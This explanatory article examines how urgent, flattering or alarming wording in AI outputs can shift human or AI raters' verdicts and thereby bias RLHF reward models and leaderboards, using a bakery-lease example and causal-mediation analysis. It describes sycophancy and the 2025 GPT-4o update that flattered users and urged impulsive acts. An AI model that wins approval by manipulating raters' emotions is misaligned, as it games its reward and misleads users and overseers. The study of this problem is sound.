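# AI outputs that change the evaluator's own state through urgency, flattery or emotional arousal

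## How an answer can change the person who judges it

To evaluate an AI system, a rater, who may be a person or another AI model, reads its outputs and records a verdict, such as a score, a choice between two outputs, or a thumbs up or down. Developers use these verdicts to train systems, rank them and decide which ones to release. These uses assume that a verdict measures the output, but reading an output can also change the rater's state during judging. A text that leaves the rater hurried, pleased or frightened may get a better verdict for that reason, without being a better text. Part of this problem is known as sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice.

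Take a woman who runs a bakery and asks an AI assistant whether to sign the lease on a second shop. A plain answer might be:

> I wouldn't sign yet. The rent would take a quarter of what your first shop earns, and the lease ties you in for five years with your own savings as the guarantee. I would ask the landlord for a right to leave after two years. The offer stands until Friday.

The same claims can also follow an urgent, flattering or alarming opening. An urgent version opens, "You have to settle this now. Every hour you wait makes it harder." A flattering version opens, "Most owners never think to ask this. You plainly have a head for business." An alarming version opens, "Picture the new shop empty in February, the rent still due, your savings shrinking month after month." The plain answer and any one of these are matched versions, meaning two outputs with the same claims and reasoning,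 one of which adds urgent, flattering or alarming wording. The match is never quite perfect, because the added wording can also make a claim of a sort. For example, "Every hour you wait makes it harder" is false if the offer stands until Friday.

Urgent wording may make a rater check less. *CogManip* (2026), a benchmark for multi-turn manipulation by chatbots, defines false urgency as pressure that takes away the user's time to reflect and cross-check. Experiments that impose time pressure give some idea of how much less people check. In *Information Prioritization Underpins the Flexible Expression of Social Preferences Under Time Constraints*, players of a money-sharing game looked at an average of 1.39 pieces of information before choosing under high time pressure, compared with 2.17 under low. In *How searching under time pressure impacts clinical decision making*, participants answered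 clinical questions unaided and then again with a search system for medical literature. Searching raised their share of correct answers by 28.6 percentage points under low time pressure but by only 10.3 under high.

Time pressure seems to make people less accurate more than it makes them lenient, though. In *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias*, people sorting true headlines from false ones got 72.7% right in the control condition and 69.6% under time pressure, but the pressure did not make them more inclined to call a headline true. If that carries over to rating AI answers, an urgent answer benefits from hurry mainly when it contains a mistake that a slower rater would have caught.

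Flattery may improve a person's opinion of an answer by creating goodwill. *Alignment Without Understanding* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2025) draws on studies in which praise from a computer improved people's mood and raised their evaluations, even when they could tell that the praise was insincere. The bakery owner might then think better of the whole answer, including the lease advice. A paid rater who reads the answer on her behalf would presumably be less affected, because the compliment isn't meant for the rater.

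Alarm may narrow attention. *The Dynamic and Fragile Nature of Eyewitness Memory Formation*, a review, traces this idea to the Easterbrook hypothesis, which holds that high arousal makes a few cues stand out and obscures the others, so that a witness to a crime may notice the weapon and little else. *Dissociating and linking divergent effects of emotion on cognition* sets out a newer account, in which arousal favours whatever already has priority for the person, at the expense of the rest. A frightened owner might dwell on her savings and skim past the most useful thing in the answer, the right to leave after two years. The evidence is weaker than for hurry. Much of it concerns memory, and Kim, Vossel and Gamer (2013), in *Effects of Emotional Context on Memory for Details*, cautioned that few studies had tested the attention explanation and that earlier findings were partly inconclusive.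 Whether narrower attention helps an answer also depends on whether the vivid part is the good part.

### Where the verdicts go

Lambert's textbook on training language models, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), describes the usual ways of collecting people's judgments of answers. A rater may score a single answer from 1 to 5. More commonly, the rater sees two answers to the same request and marks a preference, often on a graded scale that developers then reduce to a win or loss. Chatbot users click a thumbs up or down. Lambert also mentions an unsettled question, inspired by researcher John Schulman, about whether the person who wrote the request should also judge the answers. Separating the two roles might reduce sycophancy, but it makes long conversations impractical to collect.

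In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers use these verdicts to train a reward model, which predicts which outputs raters prefer. The reward model gives each answer a number $r$, and the standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, connects those numbers to choices:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Two answers with equal scores are equally likely to win. Developers then train the AI system to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

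The formula has no term for why a rater preferred A. Suppose urgent wording raises an answer's wins against a plainly worded version from 50 in 100 to 53. A reward model that fits those choices exactly will score the urgent version higher by $\log(0.53/0.47)$, about 0.12. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, do the same calculation for raters under stress and trace the effect through training. Developers normally penalise a system for moving away from its starting point. With a penalty of strength $\lambda$, the ideal trained system multiplies the odds of the favoured answer by $e^{0.12/\lambda}$. At $\lambda = 0.1$, that is a factor of about 3.3, from a preference too small for anyone to notice in a few dozen verdicts. These inputs are illustrative, and nobody has measured how large the effect is in a real training run.

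Verdicts are also used to rank finished systems. Visitors to Arena, a public website, send a request to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. The site's operators fit the same Bradley–Terry formula to the votes to compute a leaderboard, as Arena's *FAQ* explains. Companies enter unreleased models under code names, and the votes can influence which ones the companies proceed with.

In April 2025 OpenAI relied on users' judgments both to train a model and to approve it. According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025), an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, added users' thumbs up and down to the reward signals. The company then tried the new version on a small number of users, who seemed to like it, but some expert testers felt that something was slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway and began to withdraw it within days because it flattered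 people, fuelled their anger and urged them into impulsive acts. Such behaviour might well change a rater's mood, but the case doesn't show that mood led to the approval, since users may simply have liked being agreed with.

### Reasons, taste and the rater's state

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook, warns that preference data are not ground truth, because raters judge under particular instructions and sometimes under time pressure. Rater state here means the rater's mood, arousal and sense of time pressure at the moment of judging. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use the term more broadly, to include attention and self-regulation, and are interested in lasting shifts caused by the job, such as the strain of reading distressing material all day. That strain is present whichever answer the rater is reading, whereas in the bakery case the answer on the screen causes the state,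 which can differ between the two answers in a single comparison.

Influence through the rater's state is the part of an output's effect on the verdict that arises because the output changed that state. Suppose the bakery owner is the rater, and she reads the flattering version but stays in the mood the plain version would have left her in. Any advantage the flattering version then loses came through her state, and the rest came some other way.

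An answer can change a rater's verdict by giving reasons. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) distinguishes rational persuasion, which offers facts and evidence that hold up under the listener's scrutiny, from manipulation, which circumvents or degrades the listener's capacity to reason. An owner who reads her lease, confirms the answer's claim that it ties her in for five years and gives the answer a thumbs up has responded to a reason, whatever she felt at the time. Influence through the rater's state is not always manipulation, however. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that researchers disagree about how to tell manipulation from legitimate influence, and one common definition requires a goal that the target doesn't fully grasp. A text can change a rater's mood even if nobody intended it to and everything in it is true. An accurate account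 of a real danger also frightens people, and sometimes their fear is a proper ground for the verdict.

Raters can also prefer a warm answer as a matter of taste, even if it doesn't affect their mood. Lambert gives two replies to someone who is panicking about a presentation. The blunt one recommends practice, sleep and less overthinking. The warm one acknowledges the stress before suggesting a single run-through. Many calm raters would pick the warm reply because they think that is how one should talk to a panicking person.

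Votes alone are not enough to tell whether an answer matched voters' tastes or changed their emotional state. Arena estimates how much features such as length, formatting, emojis and emotional tone sway its voters, and adjusts its rankings accordingly. This can remove the advantage a cheerful tone gives a model, but it doesn't establish whether voters liked the cheerful prose or were put in a cheerful mood by it, because either would produce the same pattern of wins.

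### Feelings from the thing judged and feelings from elsewhere

Psychologists who study mood and judgment distinguish integral feelings, which come from the thing being judged, from incidental feelings, which have an unrelated cause. *The Arithmetic of Emotion* (Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a fundraiser who stops a walker eating ice cream in a sunny park and shows them a photograph of a starving seven-year-old. The walker's pity for the child is integral and the good mood from the sunshine is incidental, and both may affect the donation. The review treats the integral feeling as a genuine reaction to its object and the incidental one as a possible source of bias, since people easily mistake one for the other. In one well-known case, finding a coin in a copying machine changed how people rated their lives as a whole. But when experimenters drew people's attention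 to the real source of a mood, such as a rainy day, its influence on their judgments tended to disappear.

The owner's alarm at the third reworded answer fits neither category well. It is integral in that the answer caused it, but as evidence about the advice it is closer to the sunshine. Her fear is about an empty shop in February, while she is supposed to be judging the quality of the advice, and the same advice in plain wording would have left her fairly calm. Likewise, the pleasure of a compliment is about the reader rather than the lease, and a sense of hurry is hardly about anything.

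People correct for a feeling when they notice that it came from something other than what they are judging. A rater who asks where her alarm came from will correctly trace it to the text she is judging, so nothing prompts her to discount it. A warning to watch out for unrelated moods might do little for her.

A feeling can also mislead when it comes from the decision itself. Dijkstra and Hong (2019), in *The feeling of throwing good money after bad*, studied the sunk-cost fallacy, which is persisting with something because one has already paid for it. In one experiment, participants imagined situations such as watching a dull film on pay television, once with a payment of $10.95 and once with no payment mentioned. The money is gone either way, so it shouldn't affect whether to keep watching. Participants felt worse in the situations with an investment (4.41 against 5.11 on an 11-point scale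 of pleasure) and chose to persist for longer, and the difference in feeling statistically accounted for some of the difference in choice. The experimenters measured the feeling after participants read each situation and before they chose, but did not manipulate it, so something else could have caused both. In a further experiment, participants who spent a minute finding a reason for their decision felt less bad and chose a little better than those told not to think too much.

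### Setting the state from outside

An external state test puts raters in different states by means unrelated to the output and checks whether their verdicts change. For the bakery answers, an experimenter might randomly assign raters to judge with or without a countdown clock on the screen, or after a sad or neutral film. The headline experiment was a test of this kind, using time pressure and true-or-false judgments. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose comparing preference ratings under neutral conditions and under induced stress. They have not run the comparison, and they note that it would need ethical review because it could retraumatise some raters.

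The test has several advantages. Because raters are assigned at random, a difference between the groups larger than chance would produce comes from the clock or the film, not from who the raters are. The experimenter doesn't have to rewrite any outputs or guess in advance which wording is suspect. The test can also catch a distortion that ordinary quality control would miss. Developers usually check a reward model against verdicts held out of its training, but as Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out, if the same strained raters supplied both sets, the distortion is in both and the check doesn't detect it. A failed test also suggests a remedy, which is to give the raters more time or better working conditions.

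Even if raters give the same verdicts on the bakery answers with and without the clock, an answer might still gain by making them feel hurried. Västfjäll and colleagues report a study of charitable giving in which experimenters put people in a good or bad mood and then asked them for money. The good mood raised donations only when the appeal concerned an unidentified victim. It made no such difference when the appeal showed a photograph of a named person, which stirs a stronger feeling of its own. The photograph appeal would have passed an external state test, even though it did the most to move people by itself.

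The time limit also determines how hurried raters are before they start reading. The urgent version adds pressure once they are reading, and may add it equally to both groups. If so, comparing the groups would not reveal it. It is therefore unclear whether this kind of test can detect influence that the output itself produces.

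## Why varying the rater's state from outside can miss the effect

An external state test sets the state a rater starts in, whereas the influence at issue arises as she reads. Two functions keep these apart. Let $a$ be the output, $s_0$ the rater's state before she reads it, $s$ her state when she judges it, and $v$ her verdict:

$$s = g(a, s_0), \qquad v = f(a, s)$$

The function $g$ takes a text and the rater's state before reading it, and returns her state afterward. The function $f$ gives her verdict on a text in a given state. Reasons and taste work through $f$ alone, because they make the verdict depend on the text even if her state stays fixed. Influence through the rater's state needs both functions, because the output has to change her state and her state has to affect her verdict.

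Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk model how a rater's state affects her preferences ($f$), but not how the answers she reads affect her state ($g$). They average her preferences over the states found in the workforce, and this mix stays the same whichever answers she compares. They do allow for distressing prompts that upset raters during preference work, but the rater is then equally upset when she judges both answers to the prompt.

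The omission matters for the size of the effect. In one of their illustrations, a fifth of the verdicts come from strained raters, who are 15 percentage points more likely to prefer a certain kind of answer, so the pooled preference shifts by 3 points. But if an answer's own wording hurries every rater, and hurry has the same 15-point effect, the pooled preference shifts by the full 15 points.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk expect strain to make verdicts drift over a working session or after a run of distressing prompts, and they would take stable verdicts as evidence against their hypothesis. That is reasonable for strain, but urgent wording may hurry a rater as much at the start of a session as at the end. The verdicts would then show no drift even though the wording had affected the rater.

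### A worked example

The numbers here are an illustration, not measurements. Raters score the bakery advice on a 7-point scale. Its quality alone earns 3.5, and each unit of felt pressure, on a scale from 0 to 10, adds 0.3:

$$v = 3.5 + 0.3\,s$$

Real hurry may not raise scores. In the headline experiment, it made people less accurate but not more lenient. The same arithmetic would apply to a good mood or any other state that does raise scores.

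An experimenter now runs an external state test. Half the raters start at pressure 2, and a countdown clock puts the other half at 6. The plain answer doesn't change either group's pressure, so it scores 4.1 with the calm raters and 5.3 with the hurried ones. It fails the test by 1.2 points, but the failure is a false positive if it is taken as evidence that the answer changed the raters' state.

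Now suppose an urgent version raises every reader's pressure to 8, whatever it was before. Calm and hurried raters both give it 5.9, so it passes the test perfectly. But it gained 1.8 points over the plain answer with calm raters and 0.6 with hurried ones, entirely by changing their state. It passes because its effect on readers is strong enough to erase the difference the experimenter created.

Urgency might instead add 4 units to whatever pressure the rater brings. This version scores 5.3 and 6.5, a gain of 1.2 points with each group. Its gap between groups is also 1.2, the same as the harmless plain answer's, so the test results can't be used to tell the two apart.

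| Version | Raters who start at 2 | Raters who start at 6 | Gap the test measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 4.1 | 5.3 | 1.2 |
| Urgent, lifts everyone to 8 | 5.9 | 5.9 | 0 |
| Urgent, adds 4 | 5.3 | 6.5 | 1.2 |

The test compares numbers along a row. To find the influence one has to compare numbers down a column, between an urgent version and the plain one for raters who started in the same state. In terms of $g$, these are different subtractions:

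$$\text{test gap} = 0.3\,\big[g(a, 6) - g(a, 2)\big]$$

$$\text{influence} = 0.3\,\big[g(\text{urgent}, s_0) - g(\text{plain}, s_0)\big]$$

Either can be zero while the other is large.

Many developers collect choices between two answers instead of scores, and this changes which cases the test misses. Suppose a rater compares an urgent version with the plain one, returns to her starting state between the two, and chooses by the Bradley–Terry formula, with score points as its units. The version that adds 4 has an advantage of 1.2 and wins about 77% of the time in both groups, so it now passes even though its whole advantage came through the raters' state. The version that lifts everyone to 8 wins 86% of the time with calm raters and 65% with hurried ones, so the test detects that one. Assuming that the rater returns to her starting state is optimistic, though. If she reads the urgent answer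 first and is still hurried when she reaches the plain one, both get the bonus and the advantage shrinks.

Consistent verdicts look like good ones in other contexts too. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) treat consistency as a mark of a real preference. They propose checking whether a rater gives the same verdict at different times, under equivalent wordings and in a different order. Such checks would catch the rater in an existing dataset who scored the same reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. But they concede that a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will be perfectly consistent while measuring the wrong thing. Similarly, if an urgent answer hurries a rater every time, she gives it 5.9 both today and next month, and the checks miss the effect.

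The check on wording comes closest to detecting the effect, because the rater would score the urgent and plain versions differently. But it wouldn't show whether her state or her taste in wording caused the difference.

### Changing the state after reading

Varying the rater's state from outside can reveal the effect if it is done after she reads the answer. Suppose the experimenter then lowers her pressure to 2 and holds it there until she records her score. Both urgent versions now score 4.1, the same as the plain answer. If the experimenter changed nothing except her pressure, the lost gain must have come through her pressure. This procedure overrides the output of $g$, whereas the clock changed its input. Doing this to a human rater is hard, and the experimental designs that attempt it need their own assumptions.

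Whether a procedure changes the difference in pressure between readers of the two versions matters more than when it is done. Adding 3 units of pressure to every rater after reading would be useless, because the difference between readers of the urgent version and readers of the plain one would stay the same. A procedure done before reading could work if it stopped the urgent wording from raising the pressure. For example, an experimenter might tell raters in advance that the landlord's deadline has been extended, though that could also change what they think of the advice.

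In general, at least when each unit of pressure affects scores equally, the outside variation must change the difference in state between readers of the two versions without affecting their scores in any other way. If it closes that difference completely, the part of the score advantage that disappears is the influence. Testing a single output can't meet this condition because there is no second version to compare it with. Testing both versions with and without the clock meets it only sometimes. If urgency adds 4 units of pressure, the difference is 4 in both groups, so adding the clock doesn't reveal the influence. If urgency instead raises everyone to 8, the clock reduces the difference from 6 to 2, and the score advantage falls too.

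### Total, direct and indirect effects

In *Experimental designs for identifying causal mechanisms*, Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto (2013) consider the general case of a treatment, an outcome, and a mediator, a variable that may carry the treatment's effect to the outcome. Here the treatment $T$ is the wording, with $T=1$ for the urgent version and $T=0$ for the plain one. The mediator is the rater's state and the outcome is her verdict.

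For each rater $i$, let $M_i(1)$ be the state that the urgent version would leave her in and $M_i(0)$ the state that the plain version would leave her in. Let $Y_i(t, m)$ be the verdict she would give to version $t$ in state $m$. The total effect of the urgent wording on her verdict is

$$\tau_i = Y_i(1, M_i(1)) - Y_i(0, M_i(0))$$

The indirect effect holds the wording fixed and changes only her state, from the one the plain version would produce to the one the urgent version would produce:

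$$\delta_i(t) = Y_i(t, M_i(1)) - Y_i(t, M_i(0))$$

The direct effect holds her state fixed and changes only the wording:

$$\zeta_i(t) = Y_i(1, M_i(t)) - Y_i(0, M_i(t))$$

The total effect is the sum of an indirect and a direct effect, $\tau_i = \delta_i(t) + \zeta_i(1-t)$. The two terms use opposite values of $t$ so that they add up to the total. With $t=1$, the direct effect is the change in a rater's rating when she sees the urgent version instead of the plain one but stays in the state the plain version would produce. The indirect effect is the further change when she moves into the state the urgent version would produce.

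All three effects appear in the version that lifts everyone to 8 if the calm raters also like brisk prose and score it 0.5 points higher. The urgent answer then scores 6.4 and the plain one 4.1, a total effect of 2.3. The same raters would have given the urgent answer 4.6 if they had been in the state the plain answer leaves them in. The indirect effect is therefore 1.8 (6.4 − 4.6) and the direct effect is 0.5 (4.6 − 4.1).

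Influence through the rater's state is $\delta_i(1)$, which can differ from $\delta_i(0)$. If pressure raised scores only for text that told the reader to hurry, $\delta_i(1)$ would still be 1.8, but $\delta_i(0)$ would be zero because a hurried reader would not score the plain answer any higher.

The 4.6 is the difficult number to estimate. In an ordinary experiment, nobody can observe how a rater who read the urgent version would have rated the plain one, but researchers can estimate the average from a second, randomly chosen group that reads the plain version. They can't estimate the average of $Y_i(1, M_i(0))$ this way, because the raters would have to read the urgent version while in the state that the plain version would have produced.

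The statistician Fabrizia Mealli, a discussant of Imai and colleagues, thought this was more than a practical difficulty. She called such quantities ill defined and pointed out that some people may be unable to reach that state under the treatment. Perhaps nobody can read "You have to settle this now" and feel exactly as she would have without it. Mealli preferred to start with the people whose mediator the treatment doesn't change. If raters whose state the wording doesn't change favour the urgent version as much as everyone else does, the wording probably influences ratings by some route other than the rater's state.

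Her comparison has problems too. The unmoved raters are hard to identify because the experiment reveals only one of each rater's two states. They may also differ from the rest in other ways, as Mealli acknowledged. The objection seems strongest for very forceful wording. For a mild compliment, it's less strange to ask what a reader would have thought of the answer in her ordinary mood.

### Interactions

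An experimenter might find that outside pressure raises scores for the urgent version more than for the plain one, and conclude that the urgent version works by creating pressure. This doesn't follow. Imai and colleagues define a causal interaction between treatment and mediator as a case where setting the mediator has a different effect depending on the treatment:

$$Y_i(1, m) - Y_i(1, m') \neq Y_i(0, m) - Y_i(0, m')$$

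This definition includes only $Y$ and concerns $f$, whereas the claim that the urgent version creates pressure concerns $g$.

Suppose each unit of pressure adds 0.3 to the urgent version's score but only 0.1 to the plain one's, perhaps because people in a hurry like to hear that they should decide quickly, and that reading either version doesn't change the rater's pressure. As starting pressure goes from 2 to 6, the urgent version's score rises from 4.1 to 5.3 and the plain version's from 3.7 to 4.1. Wording and pressure interact strongly here, even though neither version affects its score by changing the rater's state. In the worked example, wording and pressure don't interact, but the version that adds 4 units of pressure gets its entire advantage from that increase.

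Imai and colleagues discuss an experiment by Knoch and others on the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and both get nothing if the other rejects the offer. The experimenters used magnetic pulses to dampen a brain region that earlier scans had linked to unfair offers. This changed people's responses to unfair offers more than to fair ones, so the region and the fairness of the offer interact. That doesn't necessarily mean unfair offers provoke rejection through that region. Similarly, in the charity study, a good mood raised donations only for an unidentified victim. This shows that mood and appeal interacted, but not whether the photograph of a named person worked by changing anyone's mood.

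A related inference relies on a characteristic people bring to the experiment. Testing both versions of an output while varying the rater's state from outside is an example, where the characteristic is how much pressure the rater is under at the start. *Unpacking the Black Box of Causality* (Imai, Keele and colleagues, 2011) describes a similar case from election research. Party labels on candidates had a larger effect on risk-seeking voters than on risk-averse ones, and the experimenters inferred that labels work by reducing uncertainty. That inference requires the direct effect of labels to be the same for both kinds of voter. Even then, it establishes only that the indirect effects, which operate through uncertainty, differ between the two groups, and either could be negative.

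The test in the worked example also can't separate the influence of pressure from a taste for urgent prose. The version that lifts everyone to 8 beats the plain answer by 1.8 points with calm raters and by 0.6 with hurried ones. If taste plays no part, those margins are the influences. The test would give the same results if a taste for urgent prose added 0.9 points in both groups, but the influences would then be 0.9 and −0.3, meaning that pressure lowers the answer's score with hurried raters.

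### Randomising only the wording

Because the influence lies in what the output does, a study can vary the output by giving each rater one of two matched versions at random and measuring how hurried she feels before she judges. This reliably estimates the total effect of the wording on judgments and its average effect on felt pressure, but it doesn't establish how much of the total effect came through pressure.

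Suppose 100 raters read each version and decide whether to approve it. Of those who read the plain version, 40 feel hurried, and the same 40 approve. Of those who read the urgent version, 60 feel hurried, and the same 60 approve. The urgent version appears to gain its extra approval entirely by making raters feel hurried, because hurry and approval both rise by 20 percentage points and only the hurried raters approve.

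Twenty raters in every hundred may have approved because the urgent wording made them feel hurried. But those twenty may instead be people who care a great deal about deadlines. The wording still hurries them, but they approve because it seems attentive to the landlord's Friday cut-off, and they would have approved even if they had felt calm. In that case, the indirect effect through feeling hurried is zero. Both explanations produce exactly the same counts, so a larger sample wouldn't distinguish them.

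Imai and colleagues worked out the full range of indirect effects that such data allow when the mediator and the outcome each take two values. Here their formula for $\delta(1)$ gives a range from −0.4 to 0.6. The effect could be −0.4 only if the urgent version calmed 40 raters whom the plain version would have left hurried, and lost their approval by calming them. That would be a strange population, but randomising the wording doesn't rule it out. They prove that the range always includes zero, so this design alone can never determine even the sign of the indirect effect. In a simulated population modelled on an experiment about immigration news and anxiety, the true indirect effect was 0.301, and the range ran from −0.175 to 0.825.

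Researchers usually narrow the range by assuming that the mediator is as good as random among people who received the same treatment and are alike on the characteristics measured beforehand. For raters, this means that those whom the urgent version hurried don't differ in any other relevant way from those it left calm. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, illustrates the risk of this assumption with an experiment on studying. Random assignment protects the estimate of the treatment's total effect, but once researchers add studying itself to the regression, people who love maths and read about it in their spare time make studying look more effective than it is. Raters who are easily hurried might also be more generous, or more careless, and researchers would then attribute the effect of their character to hurry.

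### Joining two separate links

In *Establishing a Causal Chain* (2005), Spencer, Zanna and Fong argued that psychologists relied too much on statistical analyses of mediators. They preferred to demonstrate the causal chain through a series of experiments when the psychological process is easy to both manipulate and measure. For AI raters, one experiment would randomise the wording and measure pressure. A second would show every rater the plain answer, randomise pressure and record verdicts. If urgent wording raised pressure and pressure raised approval, the two results would suggest, but not prove, that urgent wording raises approval through pressure.

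In their 2011 article Imai and colleagues constructed a small population in which that conclusion is false. Recast as ten raters, it looks like this:

| Number of raters | State after urgent version | State after plain version | Approve when hurried? | Approve when calm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | hurried | calm | no | yes |
| 3 | calm | calm | yes | no |
| 1 | calm | hurried | no | yes |
| 3 | hurried | hurried | yes | no |

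Of ten raters, six feel hurried after reading the urgent version and four after reading the plain one, so in the first experiment urgency raises the share of hurried raters by 0.2. In the second experiment, six approve when the experimenter makes all ten hurried and four approve when she makes all ten calm, so being hurried raises the approval rate by 0.2. Yet the indirect effect of the urgent wording on approval, through making raters hurried, is −0.2.

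The wording changes the state of only four raters, all of whom approve only when they are calm. It makes three of them feel hurried, so they no longer approve, and it calms the fourth, so she now approves. The second experiment came out positive because of the six raters who approve under pressure, but the wording never changes their state, so they contribute nothing to its effect.

The paradox doesn't depend on the one rater whom urgent wording calms. Without her, there are nine raters, both links strengthen to one third each, and the indirect effect drops to minus one third. The example only requires that the people affected by pressure are the ones who react badly to it, which is plausible.

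Measuring the total effect would sometimes expose the error. If the wording affected the ten raters only through pressure, four would approve of the urgent version and six of the plain one. But if a taste for urgent wording added four approvals, eight would approve of the urgent version. The experimenter would then find that urgency raises pressure, pressure raises approval and urgency raises approval, even though the effect of urgency through pressure is to lower approval.

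Many researchers test a mechanism only by checking whether the treatment changes the mediator. In *Assumption Smuggling in Intermediate Outcome Tests of Causal Mechanisms*, Blackwell, Ma and Opacic (2024) surveyed 487 empirical papers from three leading political science journals. Of the 161 that tested a mechanism quantitatively, about 40% used this check. Blackwell et al. prove that when only the treatment is randomised, the check can neither establish a mechanism nor rule one out.

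Flattery can raise scores through mood even when the raters' average mood doesn't change. Suppose it pleases half of the raters and irritates the other half just as much. If the pleased raters become lenient and the irritated ones judge as before, scores rise, but a comparison of average moods would miss the effect.

A null result is informative if we assume that the treatment moves the mediator in only one direction for everybody. Blackwell and colleagues think this can be reasonable, since a prompt written to anger people is unlikely to make anyone less angry. If the state and the verdict each have only two possible values, the indirect effect then can't be larger in size than the average change in the mediator. For example, if urgent wording turns only 5% of raters from calm to hurried, and calms nobody, its influence through hurry is at most 5 percentage points in either direction. For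 the two groups of 100 raters above, the assumption narrows the possible range of the indirect effect from −0.4 to 0.6 down to 0 to 0.2. The ends of the narrower range match the two accounts of the twenty. The assumption seems safer for urgency than for flattery, which some people dislike.

The second link has its own problem, because the experimenter has to produce the state by some other means. In slides for the talk *Experimental Identification of Causal Mechanisms*, Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto (2009) list three further assumptions that the chain of experiments needs. The treatment and mediator must not interact, the second experiment must not select people in a way related to the treatment, and manipulating the mediator must affect the outcome only through the mediator's value. They call the last the puppet assumption, after the puppeteer who persuades an audience that the puppets move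 by themselves.

A countdown clock probably doesn't affect raters in the same way as an urgent answer. The clock makes them feel hurried, but it also leaves them less time to read, and a rater who never reached the clause about leaving after two years will score the advice differently for that reason alone. The clock also hurries her about the rating job, whereas an urgent answer hurries her about the lease. She might resent being rushed by the text she is judging and mark it down, but score more generously when a clock makes her feel equally hurried. The clock experiment would then give the wrong sign for the second link, from the rater's state to her score.

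## When an emotional reaction is a sound part of the judgment

A rater who is alarmed by a real danger, or pleased by real help, is reacting as a good rater should. If an answer warns the bakery owner that she could lose her savings and she feels nothing, she probably hasn't taken in the warning. So a change in her state doesn't by itself make her verdict worse.

Suppose two owners read the alarming version. It correctly tells the first owner that her lease runs for five years and is guaranteed by her savings. It tells the second owner the same thing, but it has misread her lease, which lets her leave on three months' notice and puts none of her savings at risk. The answer frightens both women, and both score it higher than they would have scored the plain version. Only the first warning is warranted, so a useful criterion should separate the two cases. A feeling might count as sound because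 it fits the facts, because the rater would accept its influence if she knew about it, or because it helps verdicts match the quality of the answers.

### Feelings that fit the facts

Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, compares belief, desire and emotion to levers with ideal settings, and defines manipulation as an attempt to move someone's levers away from those settings. An emotion is at its ideal setting if it rests on true beliefs, suits the situation, and makes things stand out only as far as they are relevant. In one example, Jack and Jill are deciding whose family to visit for the holidays. Jack reminds Jill that her employer may lay people off, hoping that anxiety will make her give in. The layoffs may well be worth worrying about, but they have nothing to do with where the couple spends the holidays.

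According to Noggle, someone who describes starving children in vivid detail, so that a listener gives their suffering its proper weight, isn't manipulating the listener. In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), he similarly writes that graphic portrayals of the dangers of smoking aren't obviously manipulative, even if they tell people nothing new.

By this standard the first owner's alarm is sound and the second owner's isn't, because hers rests on a false belief about the lease. But a rater often doesn't have the facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on emotion distinguishes fear that fits its object, such as fear of a shark swimming beside you, from fear that is merely warranted by the evidence, such as fear of a realistic remote-controlled replica. If the second owner has no reason to doubt the answer's account of her lease,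 her fear is warranted but doesn't fit, like fear of the replica. She can check only whether the evidence warrants her fear, and most of that evidence came from the answer itself.

Adding more raters wouldn't necessarily help, because they could all misread the same clause and be frightened by it. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of *Rational Sentimentalism*, a book by the philosophers D'Arms and Jacobson, something is fearsome if fear of it is merited, not merely if it causes fear.

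The first owner's fear fits the lease, but she is scoring the advice. An answer can correctly identify a danger and still give useless advice about it, and her fear of losing her savings is no evidence that a right to leave after two years would protect them. Her fear does justify giving the answer some credit for warning her about something serious, though the plain version also warned her. If the fear raises her opinion of everything else in the answer, it is doing what Jill's anxiety did to the holiday plans. But if she had asked for a ghost story, her fright would be a large part of what made the answer good.

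Noggle's definition also depends on intent. It uses the setting that the influencer believes is ideal for the other person, so someone who sincerely spreads unwarranted fear isn't manipulating, though he may be doing something worse. How this applies to an AI system is unclear. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses an algorithm that tries out variations of a website and keeps those that increase purchases or votes. It could easily settle on features that people would call manipulative if a human designer had chosen them. Some philosophers would say that manipulation needs no intent, and others that the algorithm only does something like manipulation. Michael Klenk argues that manipulation involves disregarding whether an influence reveals reasons to the person influenced. Training on verdicts seems to fit that description, because it rewards whatever wins.

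Intent hardly matters to whether a verdict is sound, because an accidental scare misleads the second owner as much as a deliberate one. It therefore seems reasonable to keep Noggle's ideals and drop his requirement of intent. But then someone has to say what the ideal settings are, which Noggle thought unpromising because reasonable people disagree about whether a situation calls for anger or only annoyance. They would presumably also disagree about how much fear a five-year lease warrants.

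### Influence the rater would accept

The rater could instead decide for herself. An experimenter would tell her that the opening about February raised her score by a point, and ask whether she stands by the score.

The closest philosophical view is that manipulation is hidden influence. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, whom the encyclopedia quotes, define this as influence that people aren't consciously aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. The usual objection is that nagging and guilt trips are obvious but still seem manipulative. "You have to settle this now" is obvious too. Asking whether the rater endorses the influence works better for these cases, because a person can recognize a guilt trip, give in anyway and resent it.

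However, this criterion works poorly for the two owners. If they learn only that frightening wording raised their scores, both may well say the wording was fair, because as far as either knows, the lease is frightening. The second owner would withdraw her score once she learned about the three months' notice, but then she would be applying the first criterion with better information.

A rater who learns about an influence may also not know how much to correct for it, so a revised score isn't necessarily a better one. Studies that Västfjäll and colleagues review found that people who believe a feeling will affect their judgment tend to overcorrect, sometimes so far that their judgment runs opposite to their mood. But chronically anxious people kept relying on their mood even when experimenters pointed out its source.

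### Telling good answers from bad

The third criterion is whether the feeling helps raters tell good answers from bad ones. It resembles the philosopher Moti Gorin's account of manipulation as influence that deliberately fails to track reasons. One can't apply this criterion to a single warning. The first owner was right to raise her score and the second was wrong, and the criterion depends on how often each happens when raters read many answers.

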